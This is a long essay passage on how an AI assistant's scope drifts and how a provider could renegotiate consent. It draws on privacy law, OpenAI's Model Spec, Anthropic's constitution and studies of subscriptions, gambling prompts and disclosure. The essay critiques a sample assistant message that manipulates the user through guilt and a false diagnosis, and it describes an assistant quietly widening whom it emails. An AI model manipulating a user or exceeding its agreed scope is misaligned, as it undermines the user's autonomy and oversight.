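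In a February 2024 blog post, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices, such as using people's data to train AI, and informs them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The FTC had already acted on that view in 2023, when it accused the genetic testing company Vitagene of widening the list of companies with which it might share customers' data without properly notifying people who had already handed theirs over. The warning concerns secrecy and data that people supplied under earlier promises. Anthropic announced its change and exempted earlier conversations that users did not resume, so it mostly avoids both problems. The blog post therefore offers little protection when a company presents a choice openly but designs it to encourage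 people to agree.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) asks more. A company must collect personal data for specified purposes, and must inform people before it uses the data for a new one. Unless it has their consent or a specific law allows the new use, it must check that the new purpose is compatible with the old, taking account of five things:

- any link between the two purposes;
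- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially if it is sensitive;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption.

Denise's application letters might pass the test if her name were removed. Her midnight conversations look much harder to justify, because she was seeking comfort when she shared them, and the assistant's memory also holds her son's medical details, which the GDPR specially protects. The test depends on the setting in which she shared the information, much as contextual integrity does.

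If the company relies on consent instead, it needs a clear affirmative act from the person. The EU's highest court held in 2019, in a case about the lottery company Planet49, that a box ticked in advance does not qualify, so a switch that starts in the "on" position would not qualify either. When regulators judge whether consent was free, they must also consider whether people had to agree to data use that the service does not need in order to get the service. A company can avoid these rules by relying on its "legitimate interests", a separate legal ground. It must then weigh those interests against the person's and let her object. Meta relied on this ground in 2025 when it began training on European adults' public posts and their exchanges with its AI.

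People who have consented may withdraw at any time, and the company must tell them so before they agree. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Similarly, under Anthropic's terms, turning the switch off keeps stored conversations out of future training, but not out of training already under way or finished models. If Denise pressed "Accept" and changed her mind in November, the provider could stop using what she had written about her husband, but could not easily remove it from a model already trained on it.

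## How an assistant could raise a change of scope and settle it

Unlike a change imposed by the provider, drift in scope happens without anyone deciding on it, so someone has to notice it and bring it up. The most developed published rule on when an assistant must check back with its user covers only the assistant's authority to act. The rule is under the heading "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI added it in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions for users. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company compares the assistant to a consultant who has agreed a scope of work with a client.

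### A scope of work for an assistant

OpenAI accepts that asking the user to confirm every step of a complex job would be impractical, so the assistant sometimes has to act by itself. It may do so only within a scope that both it and the user understand. The scope states:

- which smaller goals the assistant may pursue on the way to the main one;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or using private data, and how to handle trade-offs between them;
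- when the assistant must pause for clarification or approval.

A product's design can settle some of this in advance. A programmer who has switched on automatic edits, for example, expects the assistant to change the code directly. For a larger job, the assistant can propose a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks it to book a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it intends to do and asks for corrections. The list includes a preference for non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for finishing the bookings, none of which the user had mentioned. The user can correct a wrong guess in one message.

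The assistant must then keep to the scope, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. If it cannot finish the job within the scope, or a wider scope would substantially improve the results, it must ask. OpenAI wants a structured record of each scope so that the platform can enforce and audit it. Its example has fields for the tools the assistant may use, constraints on those tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any other details. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope.

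OpenAI warns against making the scope too narrow, because users who must confirm trivial actions could start confirming everything out of habit. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions, which also suggests that people think harder about one question covering the whole job than about many questions covering its parts.

This rule would have caught some of the drift in Denise's case. Suppose she and the assistant had agreed in April that it would reply to recruiters until the end of June. The first message from the school would have fallen outside that scope, so the assistant would have had to ask before answering it. In July, its authority to write to anyone would have lapsed until she renewed it. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI says that an assistant may advise a user about a difficult situation with a peer but must never message that person on its own initiative.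 By the same reasoning, Denise's assistant may discuss the quarrel with her but may not email her husband to try to resolve it.

OpenAI has since published three versions of the Model Spec, the latest on 29 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a detailed Japanese comparison of the latest text with the August 2026 version, OpenAI has loosened the neighbouring rule on side effects, which users can now explicitly set aside. The assistant needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implies, or that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The comparison does not mention the scope rule, whose wording may have changed too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its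 models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

The 2025 rule would not have applied on the night in June when Denise first wrote about her husband. The assistant used no new tool, spent no money and missed no deadline, so nothing in its record would have changed.

### Rules for reliance and for roles

OpenAI does have a separate rule about emotional reliance. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which developers and users cannot override. Under this section, the assistant should support people's connection to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. Under the latest version, the assistant should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not replace human relationships.

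Anthropic puts more weight on what the user would want. *Claude's Constitution*, a document by Askell and Carlsmith that Anthropic uses to train its assistant, Claude, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and relying on Claude for that is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith also worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

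Both companies ask the model to make a judgement about the user, and neither rule requires it to ask her. But what Denise would endorse on reflection is a prediction, and she could be willing to agree without having agreed, as with Simmons's borrowed car. A principle in OpenAI's latest text supports asking. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says that the model may help a user to reflect, for instance before she sends an angry email, but should not treat its guess about what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In the case of the nightly conversations, the assistant may suspect that Denise would be happy to continue, or that she would regret it, but it still has to find out.

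The rules also let an assistant widen its emotional role by inference. Contextual cues and user history, as well as explicit instructions, can override the weakest defaults in the Model Spec, called guidelines. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops most of the detailed rules on style and has the style adapt to what people prefer. So although an assistant could not extend its own authority over Denise's email by inference, it could become a little warmer each week because she seems to like it, as long as it does not encourage isolation or reliance.

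*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), by Brian Earp and colleagues, explains why a change of role deserves attention of its own. It analyses relationships by how far their norms call for care, transaction, hierarchy and mating (the sexual and romantic side). A boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round. Friends may not order each other about, but they are supposed to look after each other. When Denise's assistant edits her letters, their relationship is mostly one of transaction and hierarchy, since she pays for a service and tells it what to do. When it acts as her confidant, the relationship is one of care. If she types "just send it" about a cover letter, the assistant should send it, but if she types the same words at midnight about a furious message to her husband, a good confidant would ask whether she wants to sleep on it.

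Manzini and colleagues, who described the tutor that becomes a confidant, judge such relationships by whether they benefit users, help them flourish, respect their autonomy and show appropriate care. One risk they identify is that people come to depend on an assistant for practical things while its provider makes no adequate commitment to their needs. Denise depends on her assistant to answer the landlord. Both papers focus more on why a role matters than on how a user and an assistant could settle on one.

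### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below combines the published rules to cover all four dimensions of scope. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What the assistant does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Compares present use with the last agreed scope | Proposed here; therapists have a similar duty |
| 2. Judge | Raises a change only if it is material | Research ethics, with thresholds proposed here |
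| 3. Wait | Chooses a calm moment | Proposed here |
| 4. Describe | States the change without diagnosing the user | Proposed here, drawing on both companies' rules |
| 5. Offer | Lets the user continue, narrow or stop each part | Proposed here |
| 6. Record | Writes down the answer in plain words | OpenAI's scope record, widened to four dimensions |
| 7. Review | Agrees a date for looking at it again | OpenAI's timer and time-limited trials in medicine |

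To notice a change, the assistant needs to know what the user has already agreed to. It cannot rely on the conversation for this because, as OpenAI explains in the 2025 Model Spec, a long conversation may exceed what the model can process, and the user may not know which parts it can still access. The platform therefore has to keep a short record. In Denise's case, the platform would record that in January she wanted help with job applications, in February she asked the assistant to remember her circumstances, and in April she let it reply to recruiters.

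The assistant can judge whether a change is material by using the three triggers adapted from research ethics: new kinds of information in memory, new recipients of its emails, and the end of the original purpose. The emotional role needs a fourth trigger, such as personal conversations on most days for three weeks, so that one bad night would not count. By late July, all four have happened. A careful assistant would have asked about the school when the school first wrote, but in this example the assistant did not.

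The assistant should not raise the subject at midnight, and especially not as a reply to something Denise has just confided, because she would probably take it as a rebuff. A better time is a Saturday morning when she has just finished a letter. Even then, her son or her husband may be able to see the screen. The assistant should first say only that it would like to check a few things about how she uses it, and ask whether now is a good time. If she says no, she can choose another. When she is ready, it might write:

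> You first asked me to help with job applications, and you started a new job this month. I still answer email from recruiters, and I now answer the school and your landlord too. Since June, you've also talked to me most evenings about things at home. I keep notes from those conversations and can use them when I write your email. You can keep each of these as it is, change it or stop it. If you'd rather not decide today, I'll carry on with the school and the landlord, but I'll use the evening notes only in our evening conversations. Would you like to see the notes first?

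Denise could check everything in this message. That fits the latest Model Spec, which tells the model to distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred. The assistant also explains what will happen if she doesn't answer. It won't treat her silence as agreement to the wider use of her notes, and the landlord will still get a reply.

Here is a worse version, which arrives at ten past midnight, just after she has described another argument:

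> I've noticed you're becoming emotionally dependent on me, and I'm worried about your marriage. Our talks mean so much to me. If you turn on extended memory, I can be there for you properly. Shall we do that?

The assistant has diagnosed Denise from a pattern of use, and the diagnosis may be wrong. It has also told her that she would hurt it by pulling back, which gives her a bad reason to say yes. It has not told her what it already stores. It offers only a wider scope, so she can't use the question to narrow anything. A cold message could fail her too. If the assistant wrote that her usage had exceeded normal parameters and that she should consult a professional, it would be protecting itself in the way that Askell and Carlsmith criticise.

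Suppose that Denise reads the good version, looks through the notes and deletes some of them. Her answer might produce this record:

| | By late July | What Denise chose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Email to recruiters, the school and the landlord | The school and the landlord only |
| Information | All notes available for all tasks | Evening notes kept out of email; notes about her husband's health deleted |
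| Authority | Sends every reply by itself | Sends routine replies; shows her anything about money first |
| Emotional role | Talks most evenings about her marriage | Continues when she starts it; the assistant never brings up her marriage first |
| Next review | None | 1 October |

The emotional role is harder to write down than a budget, because a platform can block a booking over $4,000 but can't limit how much a conversation means to somebody. The record therefore covers things the provider can control, such as where the notes go and who raises the subject. The provider must also make sure that the assistant has accurate information about deletion. The latest Model Spec forbids the model to make unsupported claims about what it has saved, deleted or forgotten. A chatbot that promises not to keep a photo, as one did in the interviews by Ma and colleagues, would break that rule unless it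 had good grounds for the promise.

OpenAI's shutdown timer needs some adjustment before it can serve as a review date. If Denise forgets to answer on 1 October, the assistant could warn her and then go back to drafting email for her approval. For conversation, the date should only prompt a question, so the assistant should still talk to her that night.

The agreed record would also matter between reviews. Suppose that one night in September she asks the assistant to write her sister an email using everything she has said about the marriage, which conflicts with the limit she set in July. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a similar, smaller case in which a user who had asked for help to avoid ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Under the spec, placing the order straight away and flatly refusing are both violations. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or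 would like to wait a little first. Asking this is a one-sentence way to renegotiate explicitly, and it would work well for the email too.

The lava cake case is easier than Denise's in July because the user had set a limit in advance and one request plainly conflicted with it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which sixty messages together cross a line, though no single message does, would be more useful here.

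### Most alarms would be false

A provider can notice a change in authority or stored information without guessing, because it can count the people the assistant writes to and list what the assistant's memory holds. To notice an emotional shift, the provider would need a detector that estimates from someone's use whether the assistant's role has changed, and the detector will make mistakes.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users have gone through a real shift. The detector flags 80% of the people whose use has shifted (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90% of those whose use has not (its specificity). These figures are invented and fairly favorable to the detector.

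| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shift | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No real shift | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged person has really shifted is:

P(shift | flag) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

The assistant would therefore be mistaken about roughly seven in ten of the people it approaches. They might include a novelist writing about a divorce, or someone who slept badly for a fortnight and wanted company. This happens because the group with no shift is nineteen times as large as the group with one, so even a 10% error rate in the larger group produces enough false flags to outnumber the correct ones.

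The wording should therefore suit someone whose relationship with the assistant has not changed at all. "You're becoming dependent on me" would be wrong for most of the people who read it, and insulting to some. "I keep notes from your evening conversations and can use them in your email" would be true for everyone whose assistant is set up that way. With that wording, a false alarm takes up half a minute of the novelist's time, and he may learn something about the assistant's memory.

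The 10% false-positive rate also limits how often the detector should run. If it checked everyone monthly and its errors were independent from month to month, a person with no shift would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of receiving at least one false alarm in a year. Most users would learn that these questions rarely apply to them, and would probably start dismissing them like any other repeated prompt.

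Since drift is slow, the provider can wait for more evidence. Suppose the assistant raises the matter only when the detector has flagged the same person two months in a row. If errors were independent, it would approach 32 of the 50 people with a real shift (80% of 80%) and only nine or ten of the other 950, so about 77% of the flags would be correct. However, eight more people with a real shift would go unnoticed, and the others would be approached a month later. In practice the improvement would be smaller because errors repeat. The novelist, for example, will still be writing about the divorce in the second month.

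Any detector will miss some people, so the provider should also offer everyone a short scope review on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year. Anyone who has just answered a question about a change should not be asked about it again before the agreed review.

### Talking about it may spoil it

People seldom talk to each other about the state of their relationship. Leslie Baxter and William Wilmot interviewed people about friendships and romances with the opposite sex for *Taboo Topics in Close Relationships* (1985), and found that the most common taboo topic was the relationship itself. Some people feared that talking about it would damage it. Others did not want to reveal that they might be the more committed of the two, or thought such things were better understood without being said. Denise might also prefer not to discuss her evening conversations with the assistant. Once it has pointed out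 that she talks to it most nights, she may feel self-conscious the next time she opens it.

This is a real drawback, and no wording will remove it for everyone. But only part of the reluctance that Baxter and Wilmot found applies to an assistant. Friends who avoid the subject are often afraid of learning that the other cares less. Denise already knows that she is talking to software. She might instead fear being embarrassed that it has been keeping count, and a factual tone can reduce that embarrassment.

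Avoiding the subject also has drawbacks. In *Secret Tests* (1984), Baxter and Wilmot described how people find out where they stand without asking, for example by keeping away for a while to see whether the other person gets in touch. An assistant could test Denise this way by acting a little cooler towards her to see whether she complained. That would be much worse than asking her, because it would manipulate her feelings to get an answer she didn't know she was giving.

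The assistant can also avoid asking about her feelings. Her consent matters most for where the notes go, who receives her email and whether the assistant brings up her marriage unprompted. She can decide all of that without saying what the conversations mean to her. If she would rather the assistant not mention even the number of evenings, she should be able to limit future reviews to her data and accounts.

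### Noticing requires watching

To detect an emotional shift, the provider has to analyse how people use the assistant, and perhaps what they say in their most private conversations with it. A privacy advocate could reasonably ask why people should accept closer monitoring as protection from a company that already knows too much about them.

Denise wrote about her husband to get advice, so scoring those messages for signs of attachment would be a new use of them, even though the provider already stores the conversations. It would also create new sensitive information. A label that marks her as lonely and attached would be valuable to advertisers and would harm her if it leaked, and her husband's lawyer might seek it in a divorce.

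One way to reduce the intrusion is to look at patterns of use instead of content. The time of day, the length of conversations and whether they involve any task would show that Denise's use has changed without anyone analysing what she said about her marriage. But patterns alone are less accurate, because they cannot distinguish Denise from a nurse who works nights and practises her English at two in the morning. If looking only at patterns reduced the detector's specificity from 90% to 80%, false alarms among the 1,000 users would double to 190. Better privacy would therefore mean more mistaken questions, which is another reason to make each question harmless.

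Users should choose whether the provider runs the detector. When Denise switched on memory in February, the assistant could have asked whether she wanted it to tell her if the way she used it changed a lot. If she had said no, she would still have had the fixed reviews, which need no analysis of her conversations. If she had said yes, the provider should have used the result only to decide whether to ask her, and then deleted it. It should not have added the result to her profile or used it to choose ads. Some people who declined would be unprotected between reviews, including a few who most needed to be asked, but that seems better than monitoring everyone's emotional life by default.

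### A persuasive assistant can steer the answer

The assistant that asks the question has had months to learn what persuades Denise. It knows that she feels guilty about letting people down and worries about money. It could use this without lying, by describing the benefits of the evening conversations warmly and the alternatives in one flat sentence, or by mentioning her sister at the right moment.

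OpenAI has rules against some of this. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the assistant may not pursue revenue for the company as a goal of its own. If a user on the free plan says that money is tight and asks about upgrading, the assistant should compare the plans honestly and point out that the free one may well be enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the new version, the model also should not say what it thinks people want to hear. These rules would forbid the bad version of the assistant's message. They are harder to apply when the message describes one option slightly more warmly than the other, and the company's models do not yet follow them fully.

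Providers can also change such habits without users knowing. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had updated one of its models to use fewer teaser-style phrases, such as "You'll never believe…". That change was welcome, but a company can also train a model to use such phrases more often.

The best defence is to leave little of the wording to the model. The provider could write a fixed text with blanks for the facts, such as which accounts the assistant uses and since when, and have an outside body approve it. The app would show the text on a separate screen, with options of equal size and none selected in advance. The assistant would answer Denise's questions about the text but would not recommend an option unless she asked for an opinion. The review would be less personal than a conversation, and some people would miss that, but it is still the better choice where the provider gains from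 one of the answers.

An auditor could then test whether the way the options are presented steers people. Suppose a random half of users see "keep everything as it is" at the top of the list, and the other half see it at the bottom. If 70% choose it in the first group and 45% in the second, then at least a quarter of users would have answered differently because of the layout, so their answers would be poor evidence of what they want. The same test would detect steering in the opposite direction, by a provider that fears lawsuits and wants people like Denise to stop confiding in its product.

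This kind of audit can only measure what happens on the screen where people decide. Denise reaches that screen after weeks of evening conversations, which may have influenced her answer more than any button could. To measure that influence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to warmer or cooler versions of an assistant for months, as Kirk and colleagues did for four weeks, and then ask them all the same neutral question.

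## Whether being made to decide protects people

Suppose the question about scope reaches Denise on a Saturday morning, in neutral wording, and she answers it. Whether this protects her depends on what we mean by protection. It could mean any of three things:

- Her arrangements match her considered wishes, that is, what she would want after seeing the facts and having time to think.
- She comes to less harm, such as loneliness, a leaked secret or a badly judged email to the landlord.
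- Responsibility stays where it belongs, so the provider still answers for what it designs and controls.

Denise could get one of these without the others. She might think for a week, keep the nightly conversations and be lonelier by winter. Her arrangements would then match her wishes but would not have spared her harm. A provider that ended the conversations without asking might spare her the loneliness but would ignore her wishes. Or she might choose well and be content for a year, until someone steals the notes about her marriage and the provider points out that she agreed to keep them.

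Most research on forced decisions measures only whether people behave differently afterwards, which is useful to know but doesn't show that deciding protected them in any of these senses.

### When a payment card runs out

The largest study of this kind concerns subscriptions. Most renew automatically, but when a payment card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these interruptions as a natural experiment, following about 635,000 subscriptions to ten American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, through a payment card network's records.

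The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% a month around a card replacement. The size of the drop varied a lot between services but hardly depended on whether the card expired 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Einav and colleagues then modelled how subscribers would have behaved if they had been fully attentive every month. They estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average. They predicted that requiring subscribers to make an active choice every six months would cut this extra revenue by 45%.

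This is strong evidence that many people carry on with things they would not choose again, and it further weakens the argument that Denise consents by returning. It is weaker evidence that the people who cancelled got what they wanted. Some may have liked the service, but not enough to look for their card. A second model, in which people always pay attention but find switching a nuisance, fits the data nearly as well. The researchers cannot tell which model is right, though they think inattention matters more. Of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, about a fifth came back. Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, agrees that most subscribers are inert but thinks it unclear how much this hurts them.

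Some people also anticipate the problem. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, randomly varied the trial subscription that a European newspaper offered to 1.4 million readers. Some trials turned into paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. Automatic renewal cut the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35%. At first it kept more paying subscribers, although they barely used the website. After a year it was keeping fewer. Miller and colleagues estimate that more than four in five of the readers prone to inertia knew this about themselves.

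Those readers could protect themselves because the renewal terms were on the screen before they signed up, but Denise had no such warning in January. Still, the newspaper lost subscribers by making it easy to stay subscribed by accident, so a provider that lets permissions lapse might find people more willing to grant them.

### Showing people what their phones share

A card replacement forces a decision but gives the subscriber no new information. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) tested something closer to a scope notice. The researchers followed 23 people using their own Android phones for 22 days. In the first week, they only recorded what the apps did. In the second, they gave people a permission manager, a screen for blocking an app's access to data such as location or contacts. In the last eight days, they added a daily message stating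 how often apps had used one kind of data and naming three of the apps.

With the permission manager alone, 15 people blocked 272 permissions, but the share of people using it fell from 39% on its third day to 4% on its seventh. The messages revived interest, and 16 people blocked another 122 permissions, 95 of them in direct response to a message. One man deleted a weather app after learning that it had checked his location thousands of times in a few days.

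So people who had already used the controls still changed more settings when someone showed them the facts. For Denise, this favours a message listing what the assistant has stored over a settings page that she has to remember to visit. But the study was tiny and had no separate control group. The researchers also highlighted the button for changing settings because they wanted people to press it, and they worded the alternative to stress what the user would lose. We therefore cannot assume that every blocked permission was a considered choice. A few people later restored access because an app had stopped working properly.

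Even these messages soon became less effective. People opened the settings 23 times out of 41 when they first saw a message about a given kind of data, but 11 times out of 41 when a message about the same data came four days later. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that people's preferences had not changed in so short a time, which is a good reason not to ask again.

Nobody measured whether participants were better off afterwards, but the interviews show that a recorded answer can be misleading. One woman pressed the button to keep sharing her data because she was at work and had no time, and said that otherwise she "would have definitely changed it". Her answer looks the same in the log as one from someone who had thought about it and was content.

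### Interrupting gamblers

Gambling research comes closer to measuring harm, because losing money is itself a harm. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies of messages that interrupt play. Some state how much the player has spent, some correct false beliefs about luck, and some ask whether the player is still in control. The messages changed behaviour, such as the number of bets or the amount spent, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. They changed thoughts and feelings, including what players remembered, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

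Results varied widely between the studies, and neither the setting nor the type of participant explained why. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a later review, calls the evidence on general pop-up messages mixed. In one study it describes, players who saw warnings while winning made fewer spins, but players who saw them while losing did not slow down. In another, critical messages and questions about self-control were associated with more gambling.

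A pop-up both informs and interrupts, and few studies separate the two, so it is also hard to tell which one helps. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* cites evidence that a forced break with no message can increase craving, so the benefit probably doesn't come from the interruption alone. A two-hour limit that cut Denise off mid-conversation without a message might have a similar effect on her.

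Limit-setting resembles explicit renegotiation more closely, because the gambler makes a decision that the company then records. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, randomly prompted some new customers of a Finnish gambling operator to set a deposit limit of any amount. Prompted customers did not lose measurably less than the others. Bjørseth and colleagues mention studies in which reminders helped people keep to limits they had already set. These findings are compatible, because a reminder can help someone keep to a low limit, but deciding on a very high limit doesn't restrict their gambling.

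Most of this research covers short periods. Bjørseth and colleagues excluded messages sent at intervals over weeks or months, which is how a scope review would work. They looked at bets, spending and thoughts during play, so their results cannot show whether people ended up with less debt or fewer arguments at home, or whether the amount they gambled was what they would have wanted on reflection.

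### Couples who slide

Researchers have studied the idea that deciding is itself good for a relationship. In *Sliding Versus Deciding* (2006), the psychologists Scott Stanley, Galena Rhoades and Howard Markman tried to explain why American couples who lived together before marriage were more likely to divorce. They suggested that many such couples slide into living together without discussing what it means. One partner stays over more and more often, a lease runs out, and they end up sharing a flat. The shared flat, furniture and perhaps a dog then make it harder to part, so some couples marry when they would otherwise have separated.

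On this account, the danger is acquiring constraints before making a commitment. Rhoades told the University of Denver that the risk is in living together before both partners have made "a clear and mutual decision" to marry. In a 2023 report, Stanley and Rhoades found that 34% of marriages had ended among couples who moved in together before getting engaged, compared with 23% among those who waited until they were engaged or married.

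Denise's correspondence ties her to the assistant much as a shared flat ties a couple. But the divorce figures cannot show that making a decision helped the couples, or that it would have helped her.

People who are sure of each other tend to get engaged early, so it may be their certainty that protects the marriage, with the decision only a sign of it. Couples who move in without a plan may also differ in income, religion, age or past relationships. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure, but doubt is hard to measure in retrospect, particularly after a divorce. The figures also cover only people who married. If a frank conversation leads some doubtful couples to split up before the wedding, the couples who had that conversation and still married will look more stable, even if it improved no marriage. The conversation may still benefit people by ending poor matches sooner.

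Even the link between living together before marriage and divorce depends on how long researchers follow couples. According to the Institute for Family Studies, the sociologists Michael Rosenfeld and Katharina Roesler found that couples who had lived together first were less likely than other couples to divorce in the first year of marriage, but more likely to divorce later.

A test of whether deciding helps would take couples who are about to move in together, randomly prompt half of them to talk about what the move means, and follow all of them, including those who separate. Until that is done, the theory is a plausible account of how people get stuck, but only a slight reason to think that deciding would help.

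### When disclosure backfires

A scope review also discloses information, and disclosure can do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied people who had to estimate something, such as the value of a jar of coins, with help from a better-informed adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they disclosed this incentive, the people they advised discounted the advice too little, and the advisers could become more biased. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers felt morally free to exaggerate after disclosing, and also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

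The effect of disclosure on advisers has held up better than its effect on the people they advise. In 2019, Sunita Sah directly repeated an experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and a database of replications lists hers as successful. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed the behavior of the people being advised, including how much they discounted the advice.

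Disclosure does better in other experiments, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This may help explain why disclosure worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where a notice showed people that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim. A conflict of interest is much vaguer. Denise could not tell from "We earn more if you keep talking" which of the assistant's kind replies, if any, the money had affected.

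Competition might discipline an adviser instead. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave the advisers in their experiment reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. By August, though, Denise would find it hard to switch to a competitor.

Disclosure might make the people who design an AI assistant feel licensed to exaggerate, as it does human advisers, though we have no reason to think the assistant itself would react this way. A product manager who knows that every user has seen a notice about emotional reliance may worry less about making the assistant a little warmer. The provider could also offset the notice's effect unintentionally, for example by testing many versions of the assistant and keeping whichever best holds people's attention after the notice.

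In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a much broader case against forcing companies to disclose information. They argue that mandated disclosure fails almost everywhere because it gives complex facts to people who lack the expertise to use them. Simpler forms don't solve this, they say, because each form competes with all the others. An American agency designed a much better mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but at a real closing it was one of at least 50 forms. Each lawmaker who requires a notice uses up some of the public's attention, and nobody is in charge of the total.

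This is a serious problem for scope reviews. If a law required one from every provider, Denise might hear from her assistant, her bank's assistant, her phone and her son's school in the same week. A review that works well in a trial, where it is the only one, could fail once every provider has to send one.

The argument is less convincing when it treats all disclosure alike. The Regulatory Review also published a reply pointing to cases in which mandatory disclosure had worked. In another reply there, *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), Lauren Willis accepts that disclosure has failed but blames a society that lets companies use it to take advantage of people instead of regulating those companies. A scope review also differs from a mortgage form because it gives the person something to do. Denise doesn't need to understand how a language model works to stop it from using notes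 about her husband when it writes to recruiters. But if Willis is right, the review shouldn't replace rules about what the provider may do with those notes.

### Who takes the blame after a yes

In July, Denise agreed that the assistant could keep talking to her about her marriage, as long as she was the one who started the conversation. Suppose that she and her husband separate in November, and she comes to think that the assistant's sympathy kept her from talking to him. She complains to the provider, which sends her a copy of the record showing what she chose and when.

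The provider is partly right. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorises something takes on some responsibility for what follows. Denise knew that she was talking to software about her marriage most evenings, had a fair chance to stop, and chose to go on. If she now regrets the time she spent, she bears some of the responsibility, and it would be condescending to say otherwise.

But she took responsibility only for what she could see and decide. Nobody asked her whether the provider should train the assistant to agree with whoever is typing, and she could not have judged the effects if they had. If the assistant encouraged her to see every quarrel as her husband's fault, the provider has to answer for that. It also has to answer for a theft of the notes, because she agreed to let it keep them but not to let it keep them carelessly.

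Formal consent can blur this distinction. American courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract term, and often look at whether the company hid it. A company that disclosed the term as the law required can reply that it hid nothing, so the disclosure protects the company even if the customer never read it. Lawmakers may also feel they have dealt with a problem once they require consent, and users may blame themselves for having clicked.

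To guard against this, the record could include the wording Denise saw, the options, which of them was preselected, and how long she spent on the page. Those details would support the provider's case if she had read the notes for ten minutes and changed three settings, and weaken it if she had pressed the only large button after two seconds. The law could also state that a recorded choice never excuses a provider from duties it owes to everyone, such as keeping data secure. Without a rule of this kind, a provider benefits from asking even when it doesn't help the user.

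### The rivals

Explicit renegotiation has to compete with protections that ask less of people.

| Protection | What it might do for Denise | If she pays no attention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit renegotiation | Shows her the changes and lets her keep, narrow or stop each one | Depends on what silence means | Uses up attention; can shift blame |
| Protective default | Keeps evening notes out of her email unless she says otherwise | Still protects her | The provider can press her to change it |
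| Expiry unless renewed | Ends the assistant's right to send email after six months | Protects her, but may end something she needs | Unwanted lapses |
| Outright limit | Bars the provider from using confidences to choose ads | Still protects her | Overrules people who would knowingly agree |
| Duty of loyalty | Requires the provider to put her interests before its own | Protects her if someone enforces it | Vague |

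The German experiment with cookie banners showed that defaults strongly influence what people choose. A protective default uses that influence to benefit the user. It suits matters on which most people would want the same thing, and it works from the first day, before anyone has detected drift. Its weakness is that the provider controls the screen where the user can change it, and may prompt the user to do so late at night, when they may be tired.

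Expiry does what the replaced payment cards did. Whether it is better than letting an arrangement continue depends on the people who don't answer. Let w be the share of them who would want the arrangement to go on, C the cost to a person when it continues against their wishes, and L the cost when it lapses against their wishes. Expiry does less damage if:

(1 − w) × C > w × L

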